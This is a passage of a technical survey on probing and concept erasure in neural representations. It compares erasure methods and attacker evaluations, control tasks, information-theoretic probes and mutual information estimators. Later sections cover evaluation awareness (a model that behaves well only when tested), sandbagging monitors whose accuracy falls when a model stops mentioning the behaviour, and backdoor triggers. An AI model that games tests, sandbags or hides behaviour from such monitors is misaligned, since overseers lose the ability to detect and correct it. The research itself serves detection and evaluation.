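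They tested it on two collections of tweets with race labels, one for sentiment and one for mentions, and on *Bias in Bios*, a dataset of online biographies labelled with gender and one of 28 professions. The representations came from BERT, GPT-2, DeepSeek, Llama and DeepMoji. (DeepMoji is an emoji predictor that had trained on over a billion tweets. Elazar and Goldberg had recovered race from its representations with 84.7 per cent accuracy.)

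The evaluation is more demanding than Elazar and Goldberg's. For each edited representation, Akbari and colleagues trained a neural network with two hidden layers three times from different starting points. They also used seven different settings to train a support vector machine, which classifies new examples by their similarity to training examples and can draw sharply curved boundaries. They reported the highest of the ten accuracies.

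By this standard, the earlier methods left a good deal of information about race and gender in the representations. On BERT representations fine-tuned for the main task, the gap between chance and the best earlier method was 12 points for race in the mention data, 13 for race in the sentiment data and 14 for gender in the biographies. Without fine-tuning, the gaps were 12, 9 and 8 points. Obliviator's curves fell to about chance in every case.

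One of their experiments shows why it is useful to test with several kinds of attacker. Akbari and colleagues trained a deeper network to remove the attribute in a single stage. The neural attackers scored at chance, so a researcher using only those would have reported complete erasure, but a support vector machine on the same representations reached about 80 per cent. Akbari and colleagues then used part of their own method to reduce the number of dimensions and retrained the neural attackers, which now did about as well as the support vector machine. The original representations had therefore contained the information, but the neural attackers had failed to learn from it.

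Akbari and colleagues also attacked Obliviator's output with random forests, which combine many decision trees, and with a neural network with five hidden layers. Neither did better than the original ten. The neural network's accuracy on its own training data fell almost to chance as the erasure progressed. This result is useful because a flexible network can usually memorise at least some of its training examples unless the two groups overlap closely.

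They conclude from these results that Obliviator "consistently achieves full concept erasure". Their theoretical argument is that HSIC, with suitable kernels, is zero only when the variables are independent. This holds when the true HSIC is exactly zero, but Obliviator reduces an estimate from a finite sample, using an approximate version of the kernel. They also continued the erasure until the attackers came close to chance, so the near-chance score partly reflects when they chose to stop. The results from the random forests and the deeper network are better evidence, because those classifiers weren't used to decide when to stop.

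### Two newer methods

Elazar and Goldberg returned to the problem in July 2026 with Avitan and a new method, MANCE. It trains a nonlinear probe, then moves each representation in the direction that weakens the probe's prediction. To protect other information, it limits these movements to ones that resemble the natural variation among nearby representations. It retrains the probe from scratch every eight rounds, which avoids some of the weakness of the 2018 adversary. The strongest version first applies LEACE and the variance correction.

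Avitan and colleagues compared erasers while limiting how much other information they could remove. Replacing every representation with zeros would hide gender perfectly, so they also measured accuracy on a control task, which for gender was predicting profession. When they allowed control accuracy to drop by at most five points, the strongest version of MANCE brought gender accuracy within half a point of chance on 12 of the 13 language models, while Obliviator did so on none.

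This does not directly contradict Akbari and colleagues, who let Obliviator run until the attackers were near chance. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) measured how this erasure affects profession prediction from BERT representations of the biographies. A classifier originally predicted profession with about 80 per cent accuracy. Once Obliviator had reduced gender accuracy to about 56 per cent, profession accuracy was only 56 to 61 per cent, depending on whether Obliviator had used the profession labels.

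MANCE's own near-perfect scores deserve some caution. Akbari and colleagues took the highest accuracy among ten attackers, whereas Avitan and colleagues used only one kind, a small neural network. Avitan and colleagues also reported the round of editing in which the attacker's test accuracy was closest to chance. Choosing among up to 60 rounds in this way favours the eraser, because accuracy measured on 2,400 test examples has a standard error of about one point.

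After MANCE, the attacker's accuracy on gender was 53.9 per cent for most of the models, the same as a classifier that gives the same answer every time. An attacker would get this score if there were nothing left to learn about gender, or if it had failed to train, as the neural attackers did in Akbari and colleagues' experiment. Training a support vector machine on the same representations would help to distinguish the two. Avitan and colleagues describe their figures as measurements under a fixed procedure, not as a guarantee that nobody can recover the concept.

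The method Simai and colleagues published in October 2026 uses an autoencoder whose decoder receives the person's gender or race as a separate input. The decoder can therefore rebuild the original representation even if the compressed code omits that attribute, and a penalty based on HSIC encourages the omission. On the BERT biographies, classifiers could still predict profession from the code with about 74 per cent accuracy, while their accuracy on gender was about 56 per cent.

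Their main attacker was a neural network with five hidden layers, and they added three others: a network with four hidden layers, a support vector machine and a nearest-neighbour classifier. The nearest-neighbour classifier gives each new example the majority label of the closest training examples, so it has no training process that can fail. The table shows the accuracy of the three added attackers.

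| Attacker | Gender, biographies (%) | Race, mention tweets (%) | Race, sentiment tweets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess the larger group | 53.7 | 50.1 | 63.1 |
| Neural network, four hidden layers | 55.6 | 52.9 | 64.1 |
| Support vector machine | 54.3 | 56.0 | 63.8 |
| Nearest neighbours | 56.8 | 57.3 | 62.4 |

No attacker was the best on all three datasets. For race in the mention tweets, the neural network measured a leak of under 3 points, while nearest neighbours measured more than 7. The nearest-neighbour accuracy was higher than the 56.0 per cent that Elazar and Goldberg used as evidence against adversarial training, although the two experiments used different encoders and tasks. Under the same optimistic assumption that errors are independent, a majority vote over 100 tweets would be right about 93 per cent of the time.

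### Is near-chance accuracy enough for the word "erased"?

Simai and colleagues conclude from these figures that their main findings don't depend on the choice of attacker. That is fair when comparing their method with earlier ones, which left far more of the information behind. But "erased" suggests that the information is gone, and another of their tests shows that some remains.

Simai and colleagues used a permutation test based on HSIC, which compares the measured dependence with the values obtained after shuffling the race labels. They ran it on 20 separate samples of held-out tweets at the 5 per cent level, so it should reject independence in about one sample in 20 even if the representation and race were independent. Before the erasure, the test always rejected independence with 1,000 tweets per sample. After the erasure, it never did with 1,000 tweets, but with 5,000 it rejected independence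 in 13 of 20 samples from the mention data and 10 of 20 from the sentiment data. They note that the remaining dependence takes thousands of examples to detect.

The sentiment result is striking because every attacker in the table was within about a point of chance on that dataset. This may be partly because the groups are unequal, with about 37 per cent of those tweets labelled as African-American English. Suppose a representation split the tweets into two halves, one containing 49 per cent African-American English tweets and the other 25 per cent. The best guess in both halves would still be Standard American English, so even a perfect attacker would be no more accurate than one without the representation. Yet the mutual information would be about 0.045 bits, over four times the floor implied by Elazar and Goldberg's 56 per cent. An attacker scored on its probabilities would detect this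 information, as would one tested on equal numbers from each group. An average over a whole dataset can also hide a leak in one part of it, such as gender information within a single profession.

Attackers may also know how the eraser works. Simai and colleagues tested this with toxicity in the internal states of a language model. One existing method uses an invertible map to match the averages and covariances of toxic and non-toxic states. Fresh probes on its output identified toxicity with 71.3 per cent accuracy, almost exactly what the topic of the text alone would allow. After the researchers applied the inverse of the map, fresh probes reached 84.9 per cent. Applying a fixed inverse can't add information, so the first probes had missed information that was still there. Akbari and colleagues note more generally that a network can scramble the examples from two groups together in a way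 that someone else could unscramble, so information is truly erased only if the two groups' distributions match.

Using several families of attackers partly solves this problem because they have different weaknesses, so a simple pattern is less likely to escape all of them. But they all either compare examples by ordinary distances or learn by gradual adjustment, and none would decipher an encrypted message. Ten near-chance scores are therefore good evidence that these attackers, with this much training data, could recover almost nothing, but they don't establish independence.

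Simai and colleagues prove that if the decoder can rebuild the original representation perfectly from the code and the label, and the code is independent of the label, then the code retains as much information about the original as any independent code could. The theorem assumes independence and does not prove that training achieves it, as they state clearly. It also assumes that everything else in the representation is independent of the attribute, which is unrealistic for biographies because gender and profession are related. When they gradually weakened this assumption in simulations, the attribute stayed hidden, but the code gradually lost information related to the attribute.

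The best defence of these methods is practical. They are usually meant to make decisions fairer, and for that it may be enough that the classifiers people actually use can't exploit the remaining information. Akbari and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers to predict whether a tweet mentions another user. On the original representations, the share of tweets that received a given prediction differed between the two racial groups by 21.9 percentage points. Obliviator reduced the difference to 0.6 points, which is a real improvement even if the edited representations still contain a trace of information about race.

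The same trace could matter a great deal to someone who has a hundred messages from one person and wants to know that person's race. Whether an attribute counts as hidden at 57 per cent accuracy therefore depends on the tolerance, which researchers should choose before they see the attackers' scores. Avitan and colleagues stated a threshold of half a percentage point from chance, but that is only about half the standard error with 2,400 test examples.

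## Part-of-speech probes and the control task

An attacker can fail while the information is still in the representation. A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself, which makes a network's representations look better organised than they are. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this second problem that researchers still use. The check guards against false claims that information is present, but it can't show that information is absent. Researchers who use it to choose a weaker probe are more likely to report a separation that doesn't exist.

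### Random tags for words

Hewitt and Liang studied part-of-speech tagging, the task of labelling each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. They used ELMo, a language model that gives each word a vector that depends on the sentence around it. Their probes were trained on about 40,000 hand-labelled sentences and predicted one of 45 tags from a word's vector.

For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag and kept it fixed wherever the word occurred. If the draw made "dog" a preposition, it was a preposition in every training and test sentence. No rule of grammar connects these tags to the words, so a probe can learn them only by identifying each word from its vector and memorising its tag. This also works on test sentences, because most of their words occur in the training sentences too. A probe's selectivity is the difference between its two scores:

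selectivity = accuracy on real tags − accuracy on random tags.

Hewitt and Liang compared linear probes with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks with one or more hidden layers. They repeated the comparison on a harder task, predicting which other word in the sentence each word depends on grammatically. For the control task, they randomly assigned each distinct word a fixed target, which was either the word itself, the first word in the sentence or the last. The simplest probe in this comparison was bilinear, meaning linear in each of the two words' vectors.

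| Task | Probe | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Dependency | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency | MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependency | MLP, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

The linear probe and the MLP predict parts of speech almost equally accurately, but the MLP is far better at memorising arbitrary tags. Its accuracy is therefore weaker evidence of how ELMo represents grammar. Hewitt and Liang raised the MLP's selectivity to 16.6 by cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, which lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the most popular way to regularise such probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

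Measuring selectivity also changed Hewitt and Liang's comparison of ELMo's layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). They suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, and that the probe used word identity to predict the tags.

### Low selectivity is not absence

The random tags share information with ELMo's vectors. Each tag is a function of the word, and the probe's accuracy of 92.8 per cent shows that the vectors contain most of the information about the tags. A permutation test, by contrast, shuffles labels among individual examples, which breaks their connection with the representation. The control task addresses the mistake of treating a probe that looks up words as evidence that the network has learned their grammar.

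A probe can have low selectivity because it learns both the linguistic task and the control task well. In the dependency task, the MLP with one hidden layer had a selectivity of −0.7, yet it found the right word 92.3 per cent of the time. This low selectivity does not show that ELMo's vectors lack information about sentence structure.

Choosing the most selective probe can also hide information. On the dependency task, the most selective probe was the bilinear one, which was wrong on 11.0 per cent of words, compared with 6.1 per cent for the MLP with two hidden layers. Hewitt and Liang acknowledge that some information about syntax isn't available to a bilinear function, and that an MLP may sometimes be the better choice. A weaker probe gives a slightly low score in a study of grammar, but a study that claims two representations are separate would treat whatever the probe misses as absent.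 In the extreme case, the exclusive-or, a linear regression finds nothing.

Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity for parts of speech, because the real tags take fewer examples to learn than the random ones. This too is a bad idea when testing for separation, because it reduces the test's power.

A high score on the control task helps support a claim that information is absent from a representation. If an MLP can learn random tags from the representation but stays at chance on the author's gender, broken training is a less likely explanation for the failure. The random tags are therefore a modest positive control, but they show only that the probe can learn functions of the word, and gender might be stored in some other way.

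### Information or ease of extraction?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can find. Let T be the tag, R the representation and q(T | R) the probability that the probe gives to the correct tag. Then

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − E[−log₂ q(T | R)].

The last term is the probe's average loss. A better probe has a lower loss, so it gives a higher and more accurate lower bound on the mutual information. A useless probe gives a bound of zero or less. Mutual information is never negative, so such a bound holds for any two variables and isn't evidence that they are independent.

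Pimentel and colleagues also object to the random tags. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it the same tag in every sentence, so the task doesn't resemble real language. Its best possible solution is a lookup table with no learned parameters. They also see no reason to penalise a probe for memorising, since people memorise a good deal when they learn a language.

Their most radical argument starts from the data-processing inequality, a theorem that no computation on a variable can increase its mutual information with another. BERT, a later language model, computes its vectors from the sentence, so they can't contain more information about the tags than the sentence does. If different sentences always produce different vectors, the vectors can't contain less either, because somebody with unlimited computing power could recover the sentence from them. The amounts are then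 equal, whatever BERT learned in training. We would therefore learn only about the language from a perfect probe, and real probes measure how easy the information is to extract.

Like the similar result for decoder-only transformers, this argument applies only to complete states. It doesn't settle how much information a single direction or an edited representation contains, and in those cases the advice to use the strongest probe is sound.

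Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments show that even strong probes can miss information. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one vector regardless of context. By their argument, BERT's vectors determine the word and hence its fastText vector, so BERT can't contain less information about the tags than fastText does. In English, where the tags had 3.61 bits of entropy, the best BERT probe left 0.23 bits of uncertainty and the best fastText probe left 0.39, as expected. In Turkish, however, the BERT probe left 0.36 bits and the fastText probe only 0.23. BERT's estimated advantage was zero or negative in six of the 11 languages.

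Pimentel and colleagues attribute these impossible results to the difficulty of learning from a finite training set. For each estimate, they trained 50 deep networks and kept the one that did best on validation data. If their assumption about BERT holds, the Turkish probe missed at least 0.13 bits of information, apart from sampling error. That is more information than the attackers needed to reach 60 per cent accuracy in the experiments on race and sentiment.

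In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) try to measure ease of extraction directly. Suppose two people both have the representations, but only one has the tags and wants to send them to the other in as few bits as possible. If a probe predicts the tags well, the sender only has to send corrections. But the receiver also needs the probe, so the total includes the bits needed to send it.

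One way to do this is to send the tags in blocks. The sender transmits the first block without any prediction, both people train the same probe on it, and they use that probe to compress the second block. They then retrain on both blocks, and so on. With K possible tags and t₁ tags in the first block, the total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1 | its representations),

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. A probe that learns quickly saves bits early, so a property with a simple relation to the representation has a short code. Voita and Titov's other method sends a description of the probe's weights explicitly, and it gives similar results.

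Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment with an MLP with two hidden layers. On ELMo's initial word vectors, which do not yet reflect context, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3 per cent) than on real ones (93.7 per cent). Selectivity was therefore negative, although these vectors clearly contain information about parts of speech. Description length gave a more sensible result, since it was shorter for the real tags (163 kilobits) than for the random ones (267). On ELMo's first layer the difference was much larger, 85 kilobits against 470. Across ten probe designs, accuracy on the initial vectors was higher for the random tags in eight, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

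This makes description length the better way to tell grammar from memorisation, but it has the same limitation when used to claim that information is absent. Treating all tags as equally likely would take about 5,100 kilobits, so even 470 shows strong dependence. If the code were no shorter than one that ignored the representation, this would only mean that this kind of probe had found no pattern that saved more bits than it took to describe. A long code also gives little protection against attackers, who can learn the pattern once and then use it on any number of new examples.

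Usable information is a third approach, which makes the limits of the predictor part of the definition. Xu, Zhao and colleagues write V for the class of permitted predictors and f[x] for the probabilities that a predictor f gives to the values of Y after seeing x. Their formulas are

H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of E[−log₂ f[X](Y)]

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X),

where H_V(Y) is the lowest loss for predictors that don't see X.

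Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase when we process X. Suppose we predict C, the exclusive-or of the two coin flips A and B, and let V be the class of logistic regressions. The average of (A, B) is the same whether C is 0 or 1, so no logistic regression has a lower average loss than guessing 50 per cent each time, and the usable information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. If we add the product AB as a third input, a logistic regression can bring its loss as close to zero as we like, and the usable information rises to 1 bit. The mutual information is 1 bit in both cases. A layer of a neural network can likewise increase the information usable by the next layer, as happened with the country feature in the puzzle network.

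This definition resolves much of the dispute. Hewitt and Liang are right that a probe's score depends on the probe as well as the representation, and Pimentel and colleagues are right that a restricted probe can't measure the total information. Someone who claims separation should therefore choose V to match the threat or the system that will use the representation, not for its selectivity. Enlarging V can never raise H_V(Y | X), the lowest achievable loss, although with few examples the best predictor in a larger class may be harder to find. Usable information can still fall, because the larger class may also be better at predicting Y without X.

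Researchers can also bound usable information from above, which helps them support claims that information is absent. Xu, Zhao and colleagues prove that the error of an estimate shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size if V isn't too complex. But the guarantee is loose. For linear predictors of vectors with length at most 1, usable information can't exceed 0.5 nats, and their formula gives a margin of about 0.3 nats with 10,000 examples and 90 per cent confidence. Reducing the margin to 0.01 nats would take about ten million examples.

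Such a bound applies only to the chosen class. In experiments on three datasets from fairness research, features were trained to hide a sensitive attribute from one class of neural networks and then attacked with other classes. The class used in training usually extracted the least information about the attribute, which is consistent with the results from newly trained attackers on tweets.

### When the control depends on the network

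Selectivity assumes that accuracy on random tags measures only the probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found evidence against this in *Probing via Prompting*, where they used the language model GPT-2 as its own probe. Their method places learned vectors before the sentence and reads the tag from the model's next-word prediction. Training changes these vectors but not the model's weights. They ran the same tests on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights.

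| Probe | Trained GPT-2, real tags (%) | Trained GPT-2, random tags (%) | Untrained GPT-2, real tags (%) | Untrained GPT-2, random tags (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| MLP | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Logistic regression | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

On the trained model, the prompting probe scored 74.48 per cent on the control task, so it was the least selective of the three. On the untrained model, the probe could hardly learn either task, which suggests that it learns very little by itself. Li, Cotterell and Sachan conclude that accuracy on a control task depends on the representations as well as on the probe. The trained model apparently made it easier to connect words with arbitrary tags.

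They regard the prompting probe's failure on the untrained model as a strength, since an ideal probe should find little in a network that has learned nothing. But the same failure is a reason for caution when using such a probe to claim that two representations are separate. The prompting probe scored 13.14 per cent, barely above the 12.58 per cent achieved by always guessing the most common tag, so someone relying on it would have concluded that the untrained network's states contained almost no information about parts of speech. The MLP's 47.89 per cent shows that they contained a good deal.

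### Position in a chain of thought

Random labels are most useful when they imitate a specific shortcut. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) used such labels in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, a study of models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They copied the model's internal state at each step of the text into a second run of the same question, in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled the state "recovering" if the answer was then correct and "failed" otherwise, and trained linear probes to predict the label from the state.

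They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen recovering state gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one. Chance is 0.5, and the average over 25 tasks was 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B. But states from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only how far into the reasoning a state occurs.

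One set of control labels gave every position in the text a single random label. The other shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, so each position kept its success rate but the labels no longer matched the questions. For Llama, probes reached 0.615 on the first set and 0.552 on the second, which gives selectivities of 0.221 and 0.284. For Qwen, the selectivities were 0.197 and 0.263. The second control is more informative because it preserves the differences in success rate between positions, which might have misled the researchers. All 50 main probes did better on the real labels than on these shuffled ones, so position does not explain their success.

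The weakest probe shows why such controls don't help when a probe fails. On Causal Judgement, a set of questions about causes, the Qwen probe had an AUROC of only 0.52. Yet Mehrafarin and Konstas raised accuracy from 56 to 86 per cent by building a direction from each question's recovering and failed states and turning the model's state towards it before the model answered. The two kinds of state evidently differed in ways that affected the model's answers.

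Finding each direction required knowing which states had led to the correct answer for that question, and directions averaged over a whole task didn't improve accuracy overall. So the probe didn't necessarily overlook one simple signal. The difference may point a different way for each question, in which case a single linear probe would miss it.

### Prompt format and evaluation awareness

Safety researchers want to know whether models can tell a test from real use, because a model that can do so might behave well only when tested. Many have trained probes to detect this "evaluation awareness" by contrasting benchmark questions with ordinary chat. But benchmark questions also differ from chat in format, often having a fixed layout and lettered answers.

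Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two by constructing four kinds of prompt for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: test items and user requests, each in a benchmark format and a casual one. The casual test items were the opening lines of conversations from a dialogue benchmark. One linear probe was trained in the usual way, on only benchmark questions and casual user requests. A second probe, with paired training, was trained on all four kinds. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation.

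| Prompt | Usual training (%) | Paired training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Test item, benchmark format | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Test item, casual format | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| User request, casual format | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| User request, benchmark format | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The usual probe had learned the format, so it wrongly classified nearly all user requests in benchmark format as tests and missed all of the casual test items. A researcher who compared only the two casual groups with this probe would have found no difference and might have concluded that the model doesn't represent them differently. The paired probe distinguished the two groups perfectly using the same layer of the same model.

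In the usual training data, format and context always agree, so a probe can rely entirely on format. A probe that does so can't distinguish contexts when format is held constant, however clearly the model represents them. A control task with random labels wouldn't reveal this, because the problem is in the real labels.

Confounds of this kind can also distort a comparison between two probes. Suppose a probe for evaluation awareness and a probe for deception both respond to lettered answers. Their scores will rise and fall together even if the model represents the two properties separately. If one probe responds to lettered answers and the other to prompt length, their scores may be unrelated because layout and length are unrelated, even if the two properties are closely linked in the model.

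Paired training doesn't fully solve the problem. A language model had rewritten the user requests into benchmark format, and the casual test items came from a different collection than the casual requests, so the paired probe may have learned to recognise sources. The probe also classified all 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as ordinary use. Devbunova acknowledges that some of the datasets are only proxies and doesn't claim that models lack evaluation awareness.

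Here, researchers need to measure the information about context that a probe can use beyond what it can infer from the format. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* defines a conditional version of usable information for such cases. Estimating it requires examples in which format and context vary separately, and ordinary benchmarks contain few of these.

Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tested Devbunova's prompts on a larger set of open models, using the models' own classifications. The best AUROC was 0.622, and several models that had done well on ordinary transcripts fell to about chance. On another set of questions, rewording the prompts reduced one Gemma model's accuracy from 57.5 to 33.8 per cent, but probes trained on internal states from the original wording kept an AUROC of at least 0.98.

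This is good evidence that those probes don't depend on exact wording, although the rewritten prompts may still share topics or other clues with the originals. Nayan and colleagues also steered a Llama model along an evaluation direction at three layers. The model then labelled every deployment prompt as an evaluation, while steering along random directions had no such effect. A model's failure to report a distinction is thus as weak a sign that the distinction is absent as a probe's failure to find it.

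Another precaution is to match the training prompts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its probe from 16 pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic, which differ only in whether the wording suggests a test or real use. This removes the difference in layout, but a probe could still respond to words such as "benchmark".

Directions built from contrasting prompts don't always work on other kinds of input. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested whether ten probes could predict, from a model's state just before it began to reason, whether it would produce a particular marker. Four contrastive directions had median AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.56 across four benchmarks. One of them reached 0.931 on a single benchmark, but all four were below chance on ordinary chat. The best of the trained probes had a median of 0.661. A direction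 with a median near 0.5 can therefore still be a strong predictor on one kind of input.

Probes can also rely on explicit statements in the text. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* examines probes for sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), sycophancy and bias. When the researchers removed passages that revealed the behaviour, such as system prompts or written reasoning, AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points. They also trained models to show some of these behaviours without mentioning them. The sandbagging probes scored 0.51 on such models, compared with 0.89 when the text contained the evidence. The 0.89 is therefore a poor guide to how well a monitor would catch a model that sandbags without mentioning it. But we can't conclude from the 0.51 that such a model has no internal representation of what it is doing, since a linear probe that has learned to recognise telltale sentences would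 score about the same whether or not the model had one.

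## Mutual information estimators on data with known answers

Because probes can fail for many reasons, it seems simpler to estimate mutual information directly. Researchers have built many estimators and tested them on data whose mutual information they can calculate. The results suggest that estimators can help show that two representations share information, but are much less helpful for showing that they share none. A better estimator can't fix this without extra assumptions about the data.

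### Telling true pairs from shuffled pairs

*MINE* (2018) introduced the mutual information neural estimator, which starts with pairs (x, y) of representations computed from the same input. Shuffling gives a second set, in which each x sits next to the y of some other input, so that X and Y are independent. A network called the critic then gives every pair a score T(x, y), and training adjusts the critic to make the right-hand side of this inequality as large as possible:

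I(X; Y) ≥ E_true[T(x, y)] − ln E_shuffled[exp T(x, y)].

The first term raises the estimate when true pairs score high, and the second lowers it when shuffled pairs score high. The result is in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

Suppose X and Y both record the same fair coin flip. A good critic gives matching pairs a score T of ln 2 and mismatched pairs a very negative score. All true pairs match, so the first term, their average score, is ln 2. Half of the shuffled pairs match, so the average of exp T over shuffled pairs is ½ · 2 = 1, and its logarithm is zero. The estimate is ln 2 nats, or 1 bit, which is the true mutual information.

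In general, the best critic scores each pair by the logarithm of P(x, y) / (P(x) · P(y)). McAllester and Stratos (2020) give a short proof in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*. Multiplying P(x) · P(y) by exp T, where T is the critic's score, and rescaling gives an approximation of the joint distribution. The estimate falls short of the true mutual information by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real joint distribution and this approximation, which is never negative.

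The proof assumes exact averages. In a finite sample, a few very high scores can dominate the average of exp T, and if the sample misses them, the estimate is too high. MINE's estimates therefore vary a lot when the mutual information is large, and they can exceed the true value.

InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals proposed in 2018, is more stable. It takes K true pairs at a time, and for each xᵢ the critic has to pick out the right partner from all K candidates:

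I(X; Y) ≥ E[(1/K) Σᵢ ln( exp T(xᵢ, yᵢ) / ((1/K) Σⱼ exp T(xᵢ, yⱼ)) )].

The numerator in this formula, exp T(xᵢ, yᵢ), is also one of the K positive terms in the sum below it, so the fraction can't exceed K and its logarithm can't exceed ln K. With 1,024 samples, InfoNCE can never give more than ln 1,024 = 6.93 nats (10 bits), however good the critic is. *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation* (2021) gives the same argument and notes that this ceiling does no harm when the true value is only a few bits. *Tight Mutual Information Estimation With Contrastive Fenchel-Legendre Optimization* (2021) shows that with the best critic the bound approaches the true value as K grows.

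McAllester and Stratos tested InfoNCE and MINE on Gaussian data with 128 pairs per training step. When the true mutual information was 106.3 nats, InfoNCE gave 4.85, which is ln 128, and MINE gave 34.6. They had also tuned each estimator's settings using the true value, which is unknown for real data.

### Certifying large values

Their main theorem shows that this problem isn't specific to MINE and InfoNCE. Take any method that turns N sample pairs into a number B, and suppose that for every possible distribution B is at most the true mutual information at least 99 per cent of the time. Then for every distribution and N ≥ 50, with probability at least 0.96,

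B ≤ 2 ln N + 5.

With 1,024 samples the limit is 18.9 nats. To certify 100 nats, a method would need more than 10²⁰ samples.

The proof relies on values too rare to occur twice. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of X, so a guaranteed lower bound on mutual information is also one on entropy. Suppose X is discrete with a vast number of possible values. We keep the 34N² most probable values and replace the rest with 34N² equally likely values that have the same total probability. The new variable has 68N² values, so its entropy is at most ln(68N²), or about 2 ln N + 4.2.

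In N draws from either distribution, the chance that any value outside the first 34N² appears twice is below 2 per cent. Without prior knowledge of the values, those seen only once can't be told apart, so samples from the two distributions look almost exactly alike. A method that stays within the limit for the new distribution must therefore nearly always stay within it for the old one too.

*Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) states a related theorem with a limit of ln N and also concludes that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the mutual information. *MINE* had claimed much slower growth, but McAllester and Stratos traced that claim to a misapplied inequality in its proof.

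The theorem limits what lower bounds can guarantee. An estimator can still return a large number, and that number may be right. More importantly, claims of separation need an upper bound, because a lower bound can show that two representations share a lot of information but not that they share almost none. A low estimate from MINE or InfoNCE, like a low bound from a probe, is compatible with any amount of shared information.

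### A rare shared key

No method can supply the upper bound without assumptions about the data. Let X and Y each be a string of k random bits. The two strings are independent with probability 1 − 1/N and identical with probability 1/N. Each string on its own is uniformly random in both cases, so inspecting X or Y alone doesn't reveal which case occurred.

Let S record whether the strings are identical. Someone who knows X and S needs k more bits to specify Y if the strings are independent, and none if they are identical. Therefore

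H(Y | X) ≤ H(S) + (1 − 1/N) · k,

and since H(Y) = k,

I(X; Y) ≥ k/N − H(S).

For N = 1,024, H(S) is only 0.011 bits. A key of 1,024 bits then gives about 1 bit of mutual information, and this amount grows without limit as the key length k increases. A vector of 4,096 32-bit numbers can hold a key of 131,072 bits, which would give about 128 bits of mutual information.

Yet the probability that N samples contain no shared key at all is

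(1 − 1/N)^N ≈ 1/e ≈ 0.37.

Suppose a method gives a correct upper bound at least 99 per cent of the time for every distribution. When the strings sometimes share a key, it can give a value below k/N − H(S) at most 1 per cent of the time. But 37 per cent of those samples contain no key and look exactly like samples of independent strings. So when the strings are independent, the method can give such a low value at most 0.01/0.37 = 2.7 per cent of the time. For the 4,096-number vectors, it would nearly always have to give a bound of at least 128 bits when the true value is zero. If the strings could be of any length, it could give no finite bound.

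Tripling the number of samples reduces the chance of missing the key to 5 per cent, but the key could be three times as rare.

With a yes-or-no label, the mutual information can't exceed 1 bit, so a rare key adds little. Another problem arises if a fair coin flip fixes the label for each possible value of X in advance, and no value of X appears twice in the sample. X then determines the label completely, but the N labels in the sample look just like N coin flips. This is Hewitt and Liang's control task without repeated words.

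A rare key resembles a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when the prompt contains a trigger phrase. Two representations could be unrelated on ordinary prompts and almost identical on prompts with the trigger. A sample of ordinary prompts would probably miss this relationship, but an attacker who knows the phrase can use the backdoor every time.

Even an upper bound on mutual information would give only limited reassurance, because mutual information is an average over inputs. With a bound of 0.001 bits, the two representations could still share a 1,000-bit key on one prompt in a million. To learn anything about triggers, researchers need to test different inputs, for example by searching for prompts on which the representations suddenly agree.

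### Infinite mutual information and the choice of noise

The true mutual information between continuous variables can be infinite. Suppose X is a uniformly random number between 0 and 1, and Y is an exact copy of it. Each binary digit they share contributes 1 bit, and they share infinitely many digits.

*The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) explains that if a neural network adds no randomness and uses smooth, strictly increasing activation functions such as tanh, the mutual information between a continuous input and any layer is infinite. If the input is discrete, the mutual information is a constant that doesn't depend on the weights. In both cases, the network can store information about the input in arbitrarily small differences between activations.

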